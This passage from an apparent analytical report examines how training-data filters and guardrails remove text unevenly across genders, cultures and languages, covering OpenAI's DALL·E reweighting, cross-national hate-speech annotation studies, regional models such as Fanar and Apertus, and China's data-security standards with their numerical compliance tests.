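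A case at OpenAI is clearer because the company compared two models that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. Its 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how it removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for its image generator. To test the filters, it trained one smaller model on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

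OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests that the web may show women in sexual contexts more often, and that OpenAI's classifiers may have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual. The filters were deliberately strict. They removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule, because OpenAI considered it easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget something it had learned.

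The remedy was to reweight the remaining pictures so that under-represented kinds counted for more in training. OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered pictures to guess which set a picture came from. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a picture is from the unfiltered set, its weight is

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A picture with *p* = 0.8 is of a kind four times as common in the unfiltered set as in the filtered one, so it counts four times. In the first section's example, a filter halved a group's odds and its share fell from 5% to 2.6%. Counting each of the group's remaining documents twice as heavily as the others would restore the 5%. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because a very accurate one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter made rarer.

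After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. This is a good result for a simple method, but reweighting cannot recover the content of deleted pictures or help a group whose pictures were all deleted. It can also at best restore the proportions of the unfiltered web, where most pictures of chief executives already showed men.

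According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI trained its next image generator with looser broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for the worst material, partly to make the model less biased against generating women.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

Most of these studies deal only with filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also tested guardrails, to see whether the same groups are disadvantaged both in training and when the model is in use. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl for sentences that mentioned people by gender or region, and ran seven systems on them.

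Two of the four filters were word lists: Hatebase, which contains mainly racist and misogynist terms, and the C4 blocklist (labeled Shutterstock in the paper), which contains mostly sexual terms. The other two were classifiers, one from the Dolma corpus and the other HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench.

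The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
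| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The C4 blocklist and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. The other three filters showed little of this pattern. The guardrails flagged sentences about Western Europeans unusually rarely. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of them, compared with 26.2% in its baseline for other regions.

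The guardrails agreed less about what else is harmful. The researchers also ran them on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each called between 1.5% and 4.2% of these unsafe, but for different reasons:

| Guardrail | Most common categories, as a share of its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, weapons 6.7% |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
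| Qwen3Guard | Illegal acts without violence 24.0%, sensitive political subjects 22.8%, sexual material 19.7% |

These differences largely follow the lists of harms that the developers wrote. Meta's list comes from its own usage policy and emphasizes copyright and privacy. Alibaba's list includes a category for politically sensitive topics. A company that uses another organization's guardrail therefore adopts that organization's view of what is harmful.

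Finally, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information or expressed a political viewpoint. One sentence flagged by the Dolma classifier described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

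### How well the audit holds up

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates for groups on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the 76.8% figure does not mean that the blocklist would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Calculating rates this way can also create a gap between groups that the blocklist treats identically. Suppose a sample has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the blocklist flags 20 from each. If the other filters flag 20 other sentences about the first group but only 5 about the second, the blocklist's rate would be 50% for the first group (20 of 40 flagged sentences) and 80% for the second (20 of 25).

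The published figures also conflict with the paper's description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' flagging rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people the total is only 77%. Perhaps some unflagged sentences got into the comparison, or the thresholds changed between steps.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), an earlier study by the same first author, avoids this problem because it also counts unflagged text. It sampled the same Common Crawl snapshot and measured how many mentions of named people each filter would remove. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonized countries, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. So the blocklist does remove mentions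 of women more often, but at much lower rates than the later audit suggests.

Quality filters changed women's share of mentions more than the blocklist did, and in the opposite direction. A classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its examples of good text removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The blocklist alone would lower that share to 21.2%, while the quality classifier alone would raise it to 24.7%. An audit that covers only filters for harmful content can therefore get the direction of the overall change wrong. These figures cover only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, and Stranisci and Hardmeier do not report separate results for transgender people.

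A few words may well explain the result for Central Americans. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of these sentences and the slur list flagged 0.2%, as one would expect if most of the sentences came from pornographic pages that use nationalities as labels. The audit follows a United Nations scheme that counts Mexico as part of Central America, so the common adjective "Mexican" could account for much of the result. This is a guess, because Stranisci and colleagues do not report which words matched.

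They also do not give the number of sentences for each of the 17 regions, which had 9,975 in total. The Central American group must have had more than 400 sentences to produce a rate of 0.2%, but the rates for Eastern Europe are consistent with a group of only 63.

Individual words can have odd effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier listed the terms that most often triggered each word list. The top five for Hatebase included "married to" and "of white", and one of the top five for the C4 blocklist is also a man's first name.

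The students' judgements are the weakest part of the audit. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, but both kept most of what they read, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) is 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. These are probably more borderline than most flagged text, and people may be more willing to keep them.

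Some of their decisions are hard to reconcile. They wanted to remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, but keep one for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. Most developers would probably delete both as spam. Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass and acknowledge that two people cannot represent how judgements of harm vary between cultures. All the text was in English, so the audit doesn't show how these systems treat other languages.

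The audit shows that several widely used systems react strongly to sexual vocabulary, and that text about women and transgender people often contains such vocabulary. It does not reliably estimate how much of that text a developer would lose.

### Whether missing text leads to biased answers

Developers can accept much of this evidence and still argue that removing mentions of a group does not necessarily bias a model's answers. None of the text audits above compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. Dodge and colleagues came closest to linking a corpus to a model's behavior. They asked a model built on C4 to choose between ethnic groups in 294,000 questions, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers were biased in favor of "Jewish" and against "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with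 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers say they have not shown that this difference caused the model's bias. They also measured text that had passed the filter, so their results are not evidence that removing text caused the bias.

Keeping more web text could also make some biases worse. Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognized African American English were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The speakers also thought that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes. That share was higher without the blocklist, though the speakers hardly agreed on which texts did so. Deas and colleagues conclude that the sources of text may matter more than the filters. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect might do better to seek out transcripts of real conversations than to relax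 a filter.

Developers can also correct a model's output later. Early versions of DALL·E 3 tended to show people who were white, young and female unless a user asked for something else, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' requests to describe a wider range of people.

The reply is weaker when applied to a model's knowledge, because corrections such as rewritten requests do not supply language or facts missing from its training data. The FineWeb-Edu model's poorer results on tweets in African American English are one sign of such a gap. In OpenAI's own experiment with two image models, the missing pictures changed the answers.

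Developers also have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and outsiders often cannot check the filters for them. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filters only in general terms and do not publish the code. Developers can check their own filters quickly. OpenAI took a few minutes to compare word frequencies in hundreds of millions of captions before and after filtering.

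## The view that each culture needs its own filter

A developer who checks a filter still has to decide whose judgement to check it against. What people find offensive depends partly on where they live, so where the labelers live affects what a toxicity classifier learns. If Americans labeled the examples, the classifier will score the swearing in the Lagos nurse's post by American standards, and a company that uses it worldwide will apply those standards to everyone. Supporters of local filters argue that obscenity, blasphemy, insult and historical taboo differ too much between societies for one filter to suit them all. They want each society to set its own filter, or at least to supply its own labels.

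### Texts that one country accepts and another rejects

Criminal law provides some of the clearest cases. Section 86a of Germany's criminal code bans the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art. Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code allows up to 15 years in prison for insulting the king. India's law against caste atrocities makes it a crime to publicly abuse Dalits (members of the castes once called untouchable) by caste name. These acts are generally legal in the United States. *HatePRISM* (2025), which compares 14 countries, notes that freedom of speech there protects even hate speech.

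These laws restrict what people publish, not what a model trains on. But a company offering a chatbot in Thailand has an obvious reason to keep insults to the king out of its answers, and one way to do that is to delete them from the training data. A crude filter could easily remove more than the law prohibits. A blocklist of Nazi terms, for example, would delete German history lessons that section 86a allows.

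Opinions also differ on matters that no law covers. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) gives the example of LGBT issues, which people may see as a question of individual rights in the United States and as a breach of traditional morals in many Arab countries. This is plausible, but the paper compared countries using simulated people of ten nationalities, which is weak evidence of what real people think.

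For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed the same 300 memes, translated into the local language, to annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. On memes about transgender people, the American and Chinese majorities agreed only 42% of the time. Only the German annotators labeled a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" as hate speech. Women reported hundreds of sexual offenses in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which started a national argument about refugees. An annotator who had never heard of this would probably read the caption as a harmless joke about a party.

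Translating a foreign blocklist does not solve the problem either. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, adapted English examples into Indonesian and found that some insults do not translate.

### Studies in which several countries labeled the same texts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, kept the language constant by using only English posts. Of the 1,580 posts in their dataset, CREHate, 980 came from an existing, mostly North American collection. They found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for words that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had listed as local terms of abuse. They recruited 1,061 annotators in those four countries and the United States. Five people from each country voted on each post, and the majority decided that country's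 label.

Bui and colleagues used much the same procedure with 445 annotators. Both teams also pooled the votes from all countries, drew random panels of five, and measured how often two panels agreed.

| | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,580 posts | 300 memes |
| All five countries agreed | 56.2% | 44% |
| Two countries agreed, on average | 78.8% | 74% |
| Closest pair | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
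| Furthest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |
| Two random panels agreed, on average | 81% | 79% |

In CREHate, panels from two countries disagreed on about 21% of posts, while two random panels of mixed nationality disagreed on 19%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have occurred anyway, because individuals differ so much. The comparison probably understates the effect of nationality somewhat, since two panels from the same country would likely agree more often than two mixed ones. For the pairs of countries that disagreed most, the gap was also far too large to be chance.

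Only some of the disagreement was cultural. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and most often blamed sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive subjects. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain the differences between the two countries. About 85% of the explanations concerned matters such as social norms, history or unfamiliar stereotypes, and only 5% concerned language errors.

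The largest of these studies, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The countries were grouped into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each comment. The study gives no overall rate of disagreement, but raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religious groups, gay people or transgender people.

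The regions sometimes divided in unexpected ways. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment complaining about transgender athletes and students offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and the regions around India and China did not. Arab and North American annotators may have objected for opposite reasons, some to the subject and others to the hostility. A filter trained on either group's labels would delete the comment, but the two filters could treat a friendly article about transgender athletes differently.

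All three teams chose texts likely to divide people, so disagreement about ordinary web pages must be much rarer. None of them trained a filter on one country's labels and measured what it removed from a corpus. The best evidence that American norms are already spreading through AI systems comes from the judgements of finished models. GPT-4's labels on CREHate matched the American ones 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. Bui and colleagues tested five models that can read images, in 50 combinations of model, language and format, and the answers were closest to the American labels in 42 of them. Prompting in the local language changed little. These models are now old, and neither study shows which stage of training caused the pattern.

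### How the choice of annotators decides what a filter removes

One CREHate post, from Australia, mentions "special treatment" and uses a slur for Aboriginal people. The five countries labeled it as follows:

| Australia | Britain | South Africa | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | Hate | Not hate | Not hate |

A filter that followed the American label would keep the post, while one that followed the Australian label would delete it. If a developer recruited annotators in three of the five countries and followed the majority, the filter would delete the post under seven of the ten possible combinations of countries. The Americans and Singaporeans may not have known the word. In this case the imported standard would be too lenient, although critics of exported norms usually worry that foreign filters remove too much.

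Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for such cases systematically. They reanalyzed eight datasets, including CREHate and D3CODE, and sorted annotators into four groups using a map of national values from the World Values Survey. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and participation.

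One of the D3CODE comments begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries called it offensive, while all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. A majority vote of all 13 would keep the comment, eight to five. If eight raters had come from the traditional group and five from the secular one, and each had voted with their group, the vote would have removed it, eight to five.

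With so few raters, a split can also be luck. Saakyan and colleagues therefore estimate the probability *H* that more than half of a whole group would call a text unsafe, given the votes of the few who saw it. If *k* of *n* raters called it unsafe, and every possible level of support was equally likely beforehand, then

*H* = P(θ > 0.5), where θ follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution

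Here θ is the share of the whole group that would object. For the traditional group, *H* is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984. For the secular group, it is 0.5⁹, or 0.002. The probability that the traditional group would object and the secular group would not is therefore 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. The researchers consider every group with enough raters and call a text "culturally sensitive" if this probability is above 0.5 for exactly one of them.

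By this measure, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive in the four largest datasets they could test. In three of those four, most of the sensitive items were judged unsafe only by people from traditional, survival-oriented countries, whose objections a developer would most often miss by recruiting elsewhere. The measure only counts texts that one group rejects and the others accept, so it misses texts that one group would keep and the others would delete.

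The figure of roughly 10% may be too high, because the threshold of 0.5 is lenient. Suppose two groups have identical views, a comment divides each group in half, and three people from each group rate it. The comment would then count as "culturally sensitive" 22% of the time by chance alone. With a threshold of 0.7, that would fall to 3%. Most texts are less divisive and many had more raters, so the real error rate should be lower. But when Saakyan and colleagues raised their threshold to 0.7, the share of sensitive items dropped to about 3%.

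### Filtering choices in regional models

Developers of regional models have had the chance to build filters around local norms. Judging by their technical reports, they have mostly adapted their filters to the local language and introduced local values later.

*Fanar* (2025) describes an Arabic model from Qatar, trained on about a trillion tokens, 410 billion of them Arabic. Its developers noticed that a rule used for C4, which requires at least three paragraphs of 200 characters each, would delete good Arabic articles. They adapted 20 common measures of quality to Arabic punctuation and numerals. They chose a threshold for each measure by sorting documents into ten bands by score and reading 100 random documents from each band. They also removed profane, offensive and adult text with a separate classifier, and planned to filter out hate speech once the classifier was accurate enough.

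Other parts of the pipeline were less local. To find educational pages, the team followed the FineWeb-Edu method with almost the same prompt, but used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to grade a million Arabic documents. A classifier trained on those grades then removed the pages with the two lowest grades, about 20% of the data. The selection of educational pages therefore depended largely on how a Chinese model applied instructions written for English web pages.

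The toxicity filter for *Apertus*, a Swiss model, removed the same share of documents in each language it covered. The developers introduced Swiss values only in post-training, through a charter whose 11 articles draw on traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. A model from Alibaba picked out the controversial questions in a large collection, and the Apertus team added more from two other datasets, for a total of 72,698. The same Alibaba model then scored possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and Apertus learned to prefer higher-scoring answers.

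The team also asked 163 Swiss residents about the charter. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. Such high agreement is not very surprising, because the articles include principles such as courtesy and preventing harm. The survey did not include other countries, so it cannot show that these values are particularly Swiss.

Gulf developers have also applied local norms after pretraining. The Saudi government's data and AI authority chose post-training sources for its model *ALLaM* (2024) with help from local institutes that specialize in Arabic language, history and politics. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that gives each answer one score for safety and another for fit with "Arabic culture". To earn the top culture score of 5, an answer must be "highly respectful, accurate, and sensitive". Because the scores are separate, an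 operator could be stricter about one than the other.

Many regional developers cannot choose most of the filters applied to their model's training data, because they start from another company's model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from Singapore, builds on Nemotron 3, a family of models from the American company Nvidia. The team trained the smaller version on another 150 billion tokens, with an emphasis on Southeast Asian languages, and the larger one on 33.5 billion. The extra training raised the larger model's score on a set of regional tests from 49.3 to 63.4. But the model still carries the effects of whatever Nvidia removed from the original corpus, unless the added text fills the gaps.

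### Countries are not uniform

The most basic objection to national filters is that people within a country disagree almost as much as people in different countries. Davani and colleagues measured agreement within each of their eight regions, again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and found values from 0.09 to 0.14. Agreement between people in different regions was about 0.10. One group formed by moral values, with members from many countries, reached 0.18, higher than any region. But another such group reached only 0.07, so sorting people by values is not a reliable alternative.

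Saakyan and colleagues found a similar pattern across their eight datasets. Raters' cultural zone explained about 5% of the differences between them, and age, gender and ethnicity together also explained about 5%. In six of the datasets, cultural zone improved predictions even after the researchers had accounted for demographics. Culture therefore has a real effect, but a filter based on a country's majority view would still be wrong for many of its people.

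The categories are crude. The "Latin America" zone on the values map includes the Philippines. Davani and colleagues did not ask about caste, so their data cannot show whether Indians who suffer caste insults rate them differently from other Indians. Lee and colleagues note that they did not compare Singapore's ethnic groups. A later audit of Singapore, *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), found that three language communities there directed online hate at different targets but justified it with nearly the same moral arguments. The labels came from AI models that gave different estimates of how much hate there was, but the pattern held for both models tested.

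### Who gets to define a culture

A related objection is that a government or a majority often decides what counts as offensive in a culture. Thailand's law against insulting the king protects an institution that some Thais want to criticize. In a country hostile to gay people, a filter meant to respect local values could follow the majority view and delete what gay people there write about their own lives.

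A culture-specific filter could also keep abuse of gay people in the training data. Saakyan and colleagues give the example of a post that congratulates Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries. If the filter followed the second group's labels, the post would stay in, even if the people it attacks considered it harmful.

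FanarGuard's single score for "Arabic culture" has to cover a region from Morocco to Oman, with large religious minorities and many people who are not religious. ALLaM was developed in a country where criticizing the government can lead to prison, and its developers relied on experts in politics. "Culture" is a vague enough standard that an outsider would find it hard to tell a widely shared taboo from an official one, though neither fact shows that the developers suppressed anything.

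Davani and colleagues caution that if a group finds more content offensive, moderation rules for that group should not necessarily differ. This seems right, because a survey can show what people object to without settling whether anyone should remove it.

### Small languages have little text to spare

Losing text to a local filter also matters more in languages that have less of it. English has so many web pages that a developer can delete most of them and still have trillions of tokens. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) describes Arabic models from Abu Dhabi whose developers had only 55 billion tokens of original Arabic text. Because of this shortage, they filtered Arabic less aggressively than English, added 18 billion tokens of translations, and repeated the combined data about 1.6 times in training.

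*Jais 2* (2026) went further in the same direction, relaxing several of the old rules to keep more Arabic text and adding new sources, for a total of 624 billion Arabic tokens. It also included text in 17 varieties of spoken Arabic, but this came to only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the total. A filter that removed even a modest share of this text could leave some dialects with almost none.

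Apertus applied no toxicity or quality filter outside the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount of text drops so quickly beyond them. This protects small languages from overfiltering, but the model also learns from any abuse and spam in their text. In Southeast Asia, *Sailor* (2024) took the opposite approach. It expanded its list of filter words for the region's languages, trained new filters and removed duplicates more strictly. It kept about 61% of the text from two public collections that others had already cleaned.

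A local filter also needs local text to filter. The SEA-LION developers had no dedicated Filipino data for their latest models, so any improvement in Filipino had to come from what the models learned in other languages. For such languages, finding more text probably matters more than choosing the right filter.

### Deleting text, labeling it or restricting answers

A developer who wants to respect local norms can delete the offending text before training, keep it and train the model on labels identifying who objects to it, or restrict the finished model's answers.

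Deletion is the hardest method to fit to several countries at once. A developer would lose all 692 disputed CREHate posts by deleting everything that any of the five countries considered hateful, and would keep all 692 by deleting only what all five did. No single corpus can satisfy every country, and training a separate model for each would mean repeating pretraining. Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on strictly filtered text became worse at recognizing toxicity, so a model that had never seen the Australian slur might well fail to flag it.

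Labeling keeps the text and adds information about it. A developer could put a tag before the Australian post marking it as something Australians consider hateful, and the model could learn both the word and its effect. In principle, one model could then follow different norms in different places. Li and colleagues found that some toxic text makes a model easier to correct, which also suggests that keeping such text can help.

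Labels for each culture's filter are hard to get. Davani and colleagues' participants took a median of 13 minutes each, or roughly 930 hours in total for 4,554 comments. People could never label a web corpus at that rate, so a model would have to predict what each group would say. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small models to do this and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the D3CODE comments, none of the four consistently did better than a rule that calls everything unsafe. When Lee and colleagues earlier named the country in GPT-4's instructions, its agreement with Singaporean labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. Larger and newer models may do better.

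Labels also lose information when developers reduce them to a majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyzed HateXplain, a widely used dataset of hate speech, and found that 42.6% of disagreements between annotators were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Classifiers trained on the dataset were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on undisputed ones. Modeling each annotator separately widened the gap to 28 points.

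A more realistic use of labels may be to find the texts that need local readers. Saakyan and colleagues trained small models to separate comments that every group accepted from comments that only one group rejected. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. It is too inaccurate to delete texts automatically, but it could help a developer decide which texts to show to people in several countries.

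Restricting answers is the most flexible of the three. An operator can run the same model with different guardrails in Germany and Thailand, and can correct a mistake without retraining it. According to *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), the public versions of Jais had hate speech detectors and keyword filters that checked the model's finished answers. The model also retains the information needed to explain why a word is offensive or what happened in Cologne. This approach seems to suit norms that differ between countries and change over time better than deletion, which makes more sense for text that almost nobody wants, such as spam.

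But guardrails also have weaknesses. Different companies' guardrails flag different kinds of content, and users of an open-weight model can leave them out. Because an operator can change its guardrails overnight, a government can order it to do so, and users would be unable to see what the model would otherwise have told them.

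## China's view: training data must meet the state's content rules

The Chinese government restricts what a public chatbot may answer and also sets rules for the text used to train it.

The Chinese government's reasoning starts with public opinion. Its rules mainly target services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that could cover almost any public chatbot. By mid-2026, over 500 million people in China had used AI applications, according to *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a summary of warnings from China's Ministry of State Security. The ministry fears that cheap, persuasive, human-sounding AI text could threaten the country's ideological security and the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese newspapers and websites already have to follow content rules, so from this point of view it would be odd to exempt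 chatbots, which reach hundreds of millions of people. Chatbots' answers must respect "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) states in the introduction to *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) that training data directly determines the quality and safety of a model's output. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out". In this view, removing calls to overthrow the state is the same kind of work as removing pornography, and the official list of risks groups the two together.

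CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the SAMR document as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). CSET explains in a note that "safety" in the draft includes protecting people from physical harm and disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering accounts of China.

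### From general measures to numerical tests

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The government issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Their clauses are fairly abstract. For example, one requires "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The government enforces the rules mainly through registration, in which a company documents how it complies before offering a model to the public.

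The national committee for cybersecurity standards published a technical document in February 2024 to tell companies what would count as compliance, and a draft national standard followed in May. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and CSET has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Its drafters included companies that have to meet its tests, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

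Two companion standards took effect on the same day. GB/T 45652, SAMR's standard on pretraining data, became stricter between the draft and the final text. The final version caps banned content in a single source at 5%, while the 2024 draft had no cap. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which covers the example answers and ratings that developers use in post-training, became looser. Bit Wise reports that the draft required at least 30% of these examples to teach the model to respond safely. The final text recommends 3%.

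### The tests a developer has to pass

The main standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Text counts as "illegal and unhealthy information" if it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The other two risks are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The table shows the main tests.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
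| Each source, before collection | A random sample | At most 5% banned content |
| Data collected from each source | A random sample | At most 5% banned content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by machine | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
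| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Between the second and third rows, the developer must also filter all the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

Suppose a website has 100,000 documents, 4,900 of which contain banned content, and treat it as the whole corpus. At 4.9%, the source passes both 5% tests. But the machine check allows no more than 2% of the remaining documents to be violations. If the filter removes only violations, 95,100 acceptable documents remain, and the number of violations *v* that can stay with them must satisfy

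*v* / (95,100 + *v*) ≤ 0.02

At most 1,940 violations can remain, so the developer has to remove at least 2,960 of the 4,900. The 96% threshold for the hand check would require removing only 938.

If the website had 5,100 violations instead of 4,900, it would fail the first test, and the developer could not collect any of it, including the 94,900 acceptable documents. The ceiling could therefore exclude an entire news site because one article in fifteen criticizes the Party, even if the rest are about sports and weather.

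Whether data passes can depend on what counts as a source, which the standard defines to include a domain name, a data provider and an open-source dataset. Suppose a dataset combines 100 websites of equal size, and four contain only banned text. The dataset passes at 4% if it counts as one source, but those four websites fail if each counts separately. A rule in GB/T 45652 seems to support counting the whole dataset as one source. It requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources of Chinese text, which would be unworkable for a web corpus if every domain counted separately.

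GB/T 45654 also requires developers who use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it doesn't specify a ratio. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. This rule could change a corpus even if every foreign document passed the content tests, because adding domestic text reduces the foreign share.

### How much banned text can remain

The 98% threshold probably makes the machine check look stronger than it is. Developers may use keywords and classifiers both to filter the data and to test the result. A developer who deletes everything its tools flag, then tests the corpus with the same tools and thresholds, will score 100% because the test will miss whatever the filter missed.

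The hand check is more independent. A random sample of 4,000 documents is large enough to estimate the overall rate of violations to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the corpus is. But it is a poor test of whether a particular subject is missing. If one document in 100,000 describes a banned event, a corpus of ten billion documents would have 100,000 of them, yet there is a 96% chance that the sample would contain none.

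In a corpus of that size, the permitted 2% amounts to 200 million pages. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove nearly everything relevant to biological weapons to keep a model from learning about them, and the Chinese tests do not require such thorough filtering. A model trained on data that meets the requirements could still learn a great deal about banned subjects, which is one reason the rules also cover its answers.

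The data tests also do not limit how much acceptable text a filter may delete, so a developer can pass them more easily by removing every page that mentions a sensitive name.

### Keywords and questions the model must answer

Developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The library must cover all 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so developers have a lot of freedom in choosing the rest.

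Weekly updates to the keyword list are more useful for a running chatbot than for a training corpus. Adding a word after pretraining can block a question about last week's protest, but it cannot remove what the model has already learned.

GB/T 45652 requires separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language, and recommends rules that account for that language's grammar and context. It also calls for a library of ambiguous terms. These requirements are sensible because translated blocklists work badly. Under the standard, a Chinese company offering a chatbot in Indonesian also has to look for politically sensitive Indonesian text.

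The question banks prevent developers from complying in the simplest way, by building a model that avoids politics altogether. Developers must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each.

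A developer needs to keep enough text about the political system for its model to answer questions on the subject acceptably, and the content rules make official accounts the safest text to keep. The requirement to answer may therefore affect what a model learns about politics as much as the requirement to delete certain text.

Developers can teach a model acceptable answers directly during post-training. The annotation standard recommends at least 200 safety examples for each risk, and developers must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety examples fail review. The safety examples printed in the standard are mild. One teaches a model to refuse to help someone download pirated software, and another teaches it to explain why perpetual motion machines are impossible.

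### How the lists compare with Western filters

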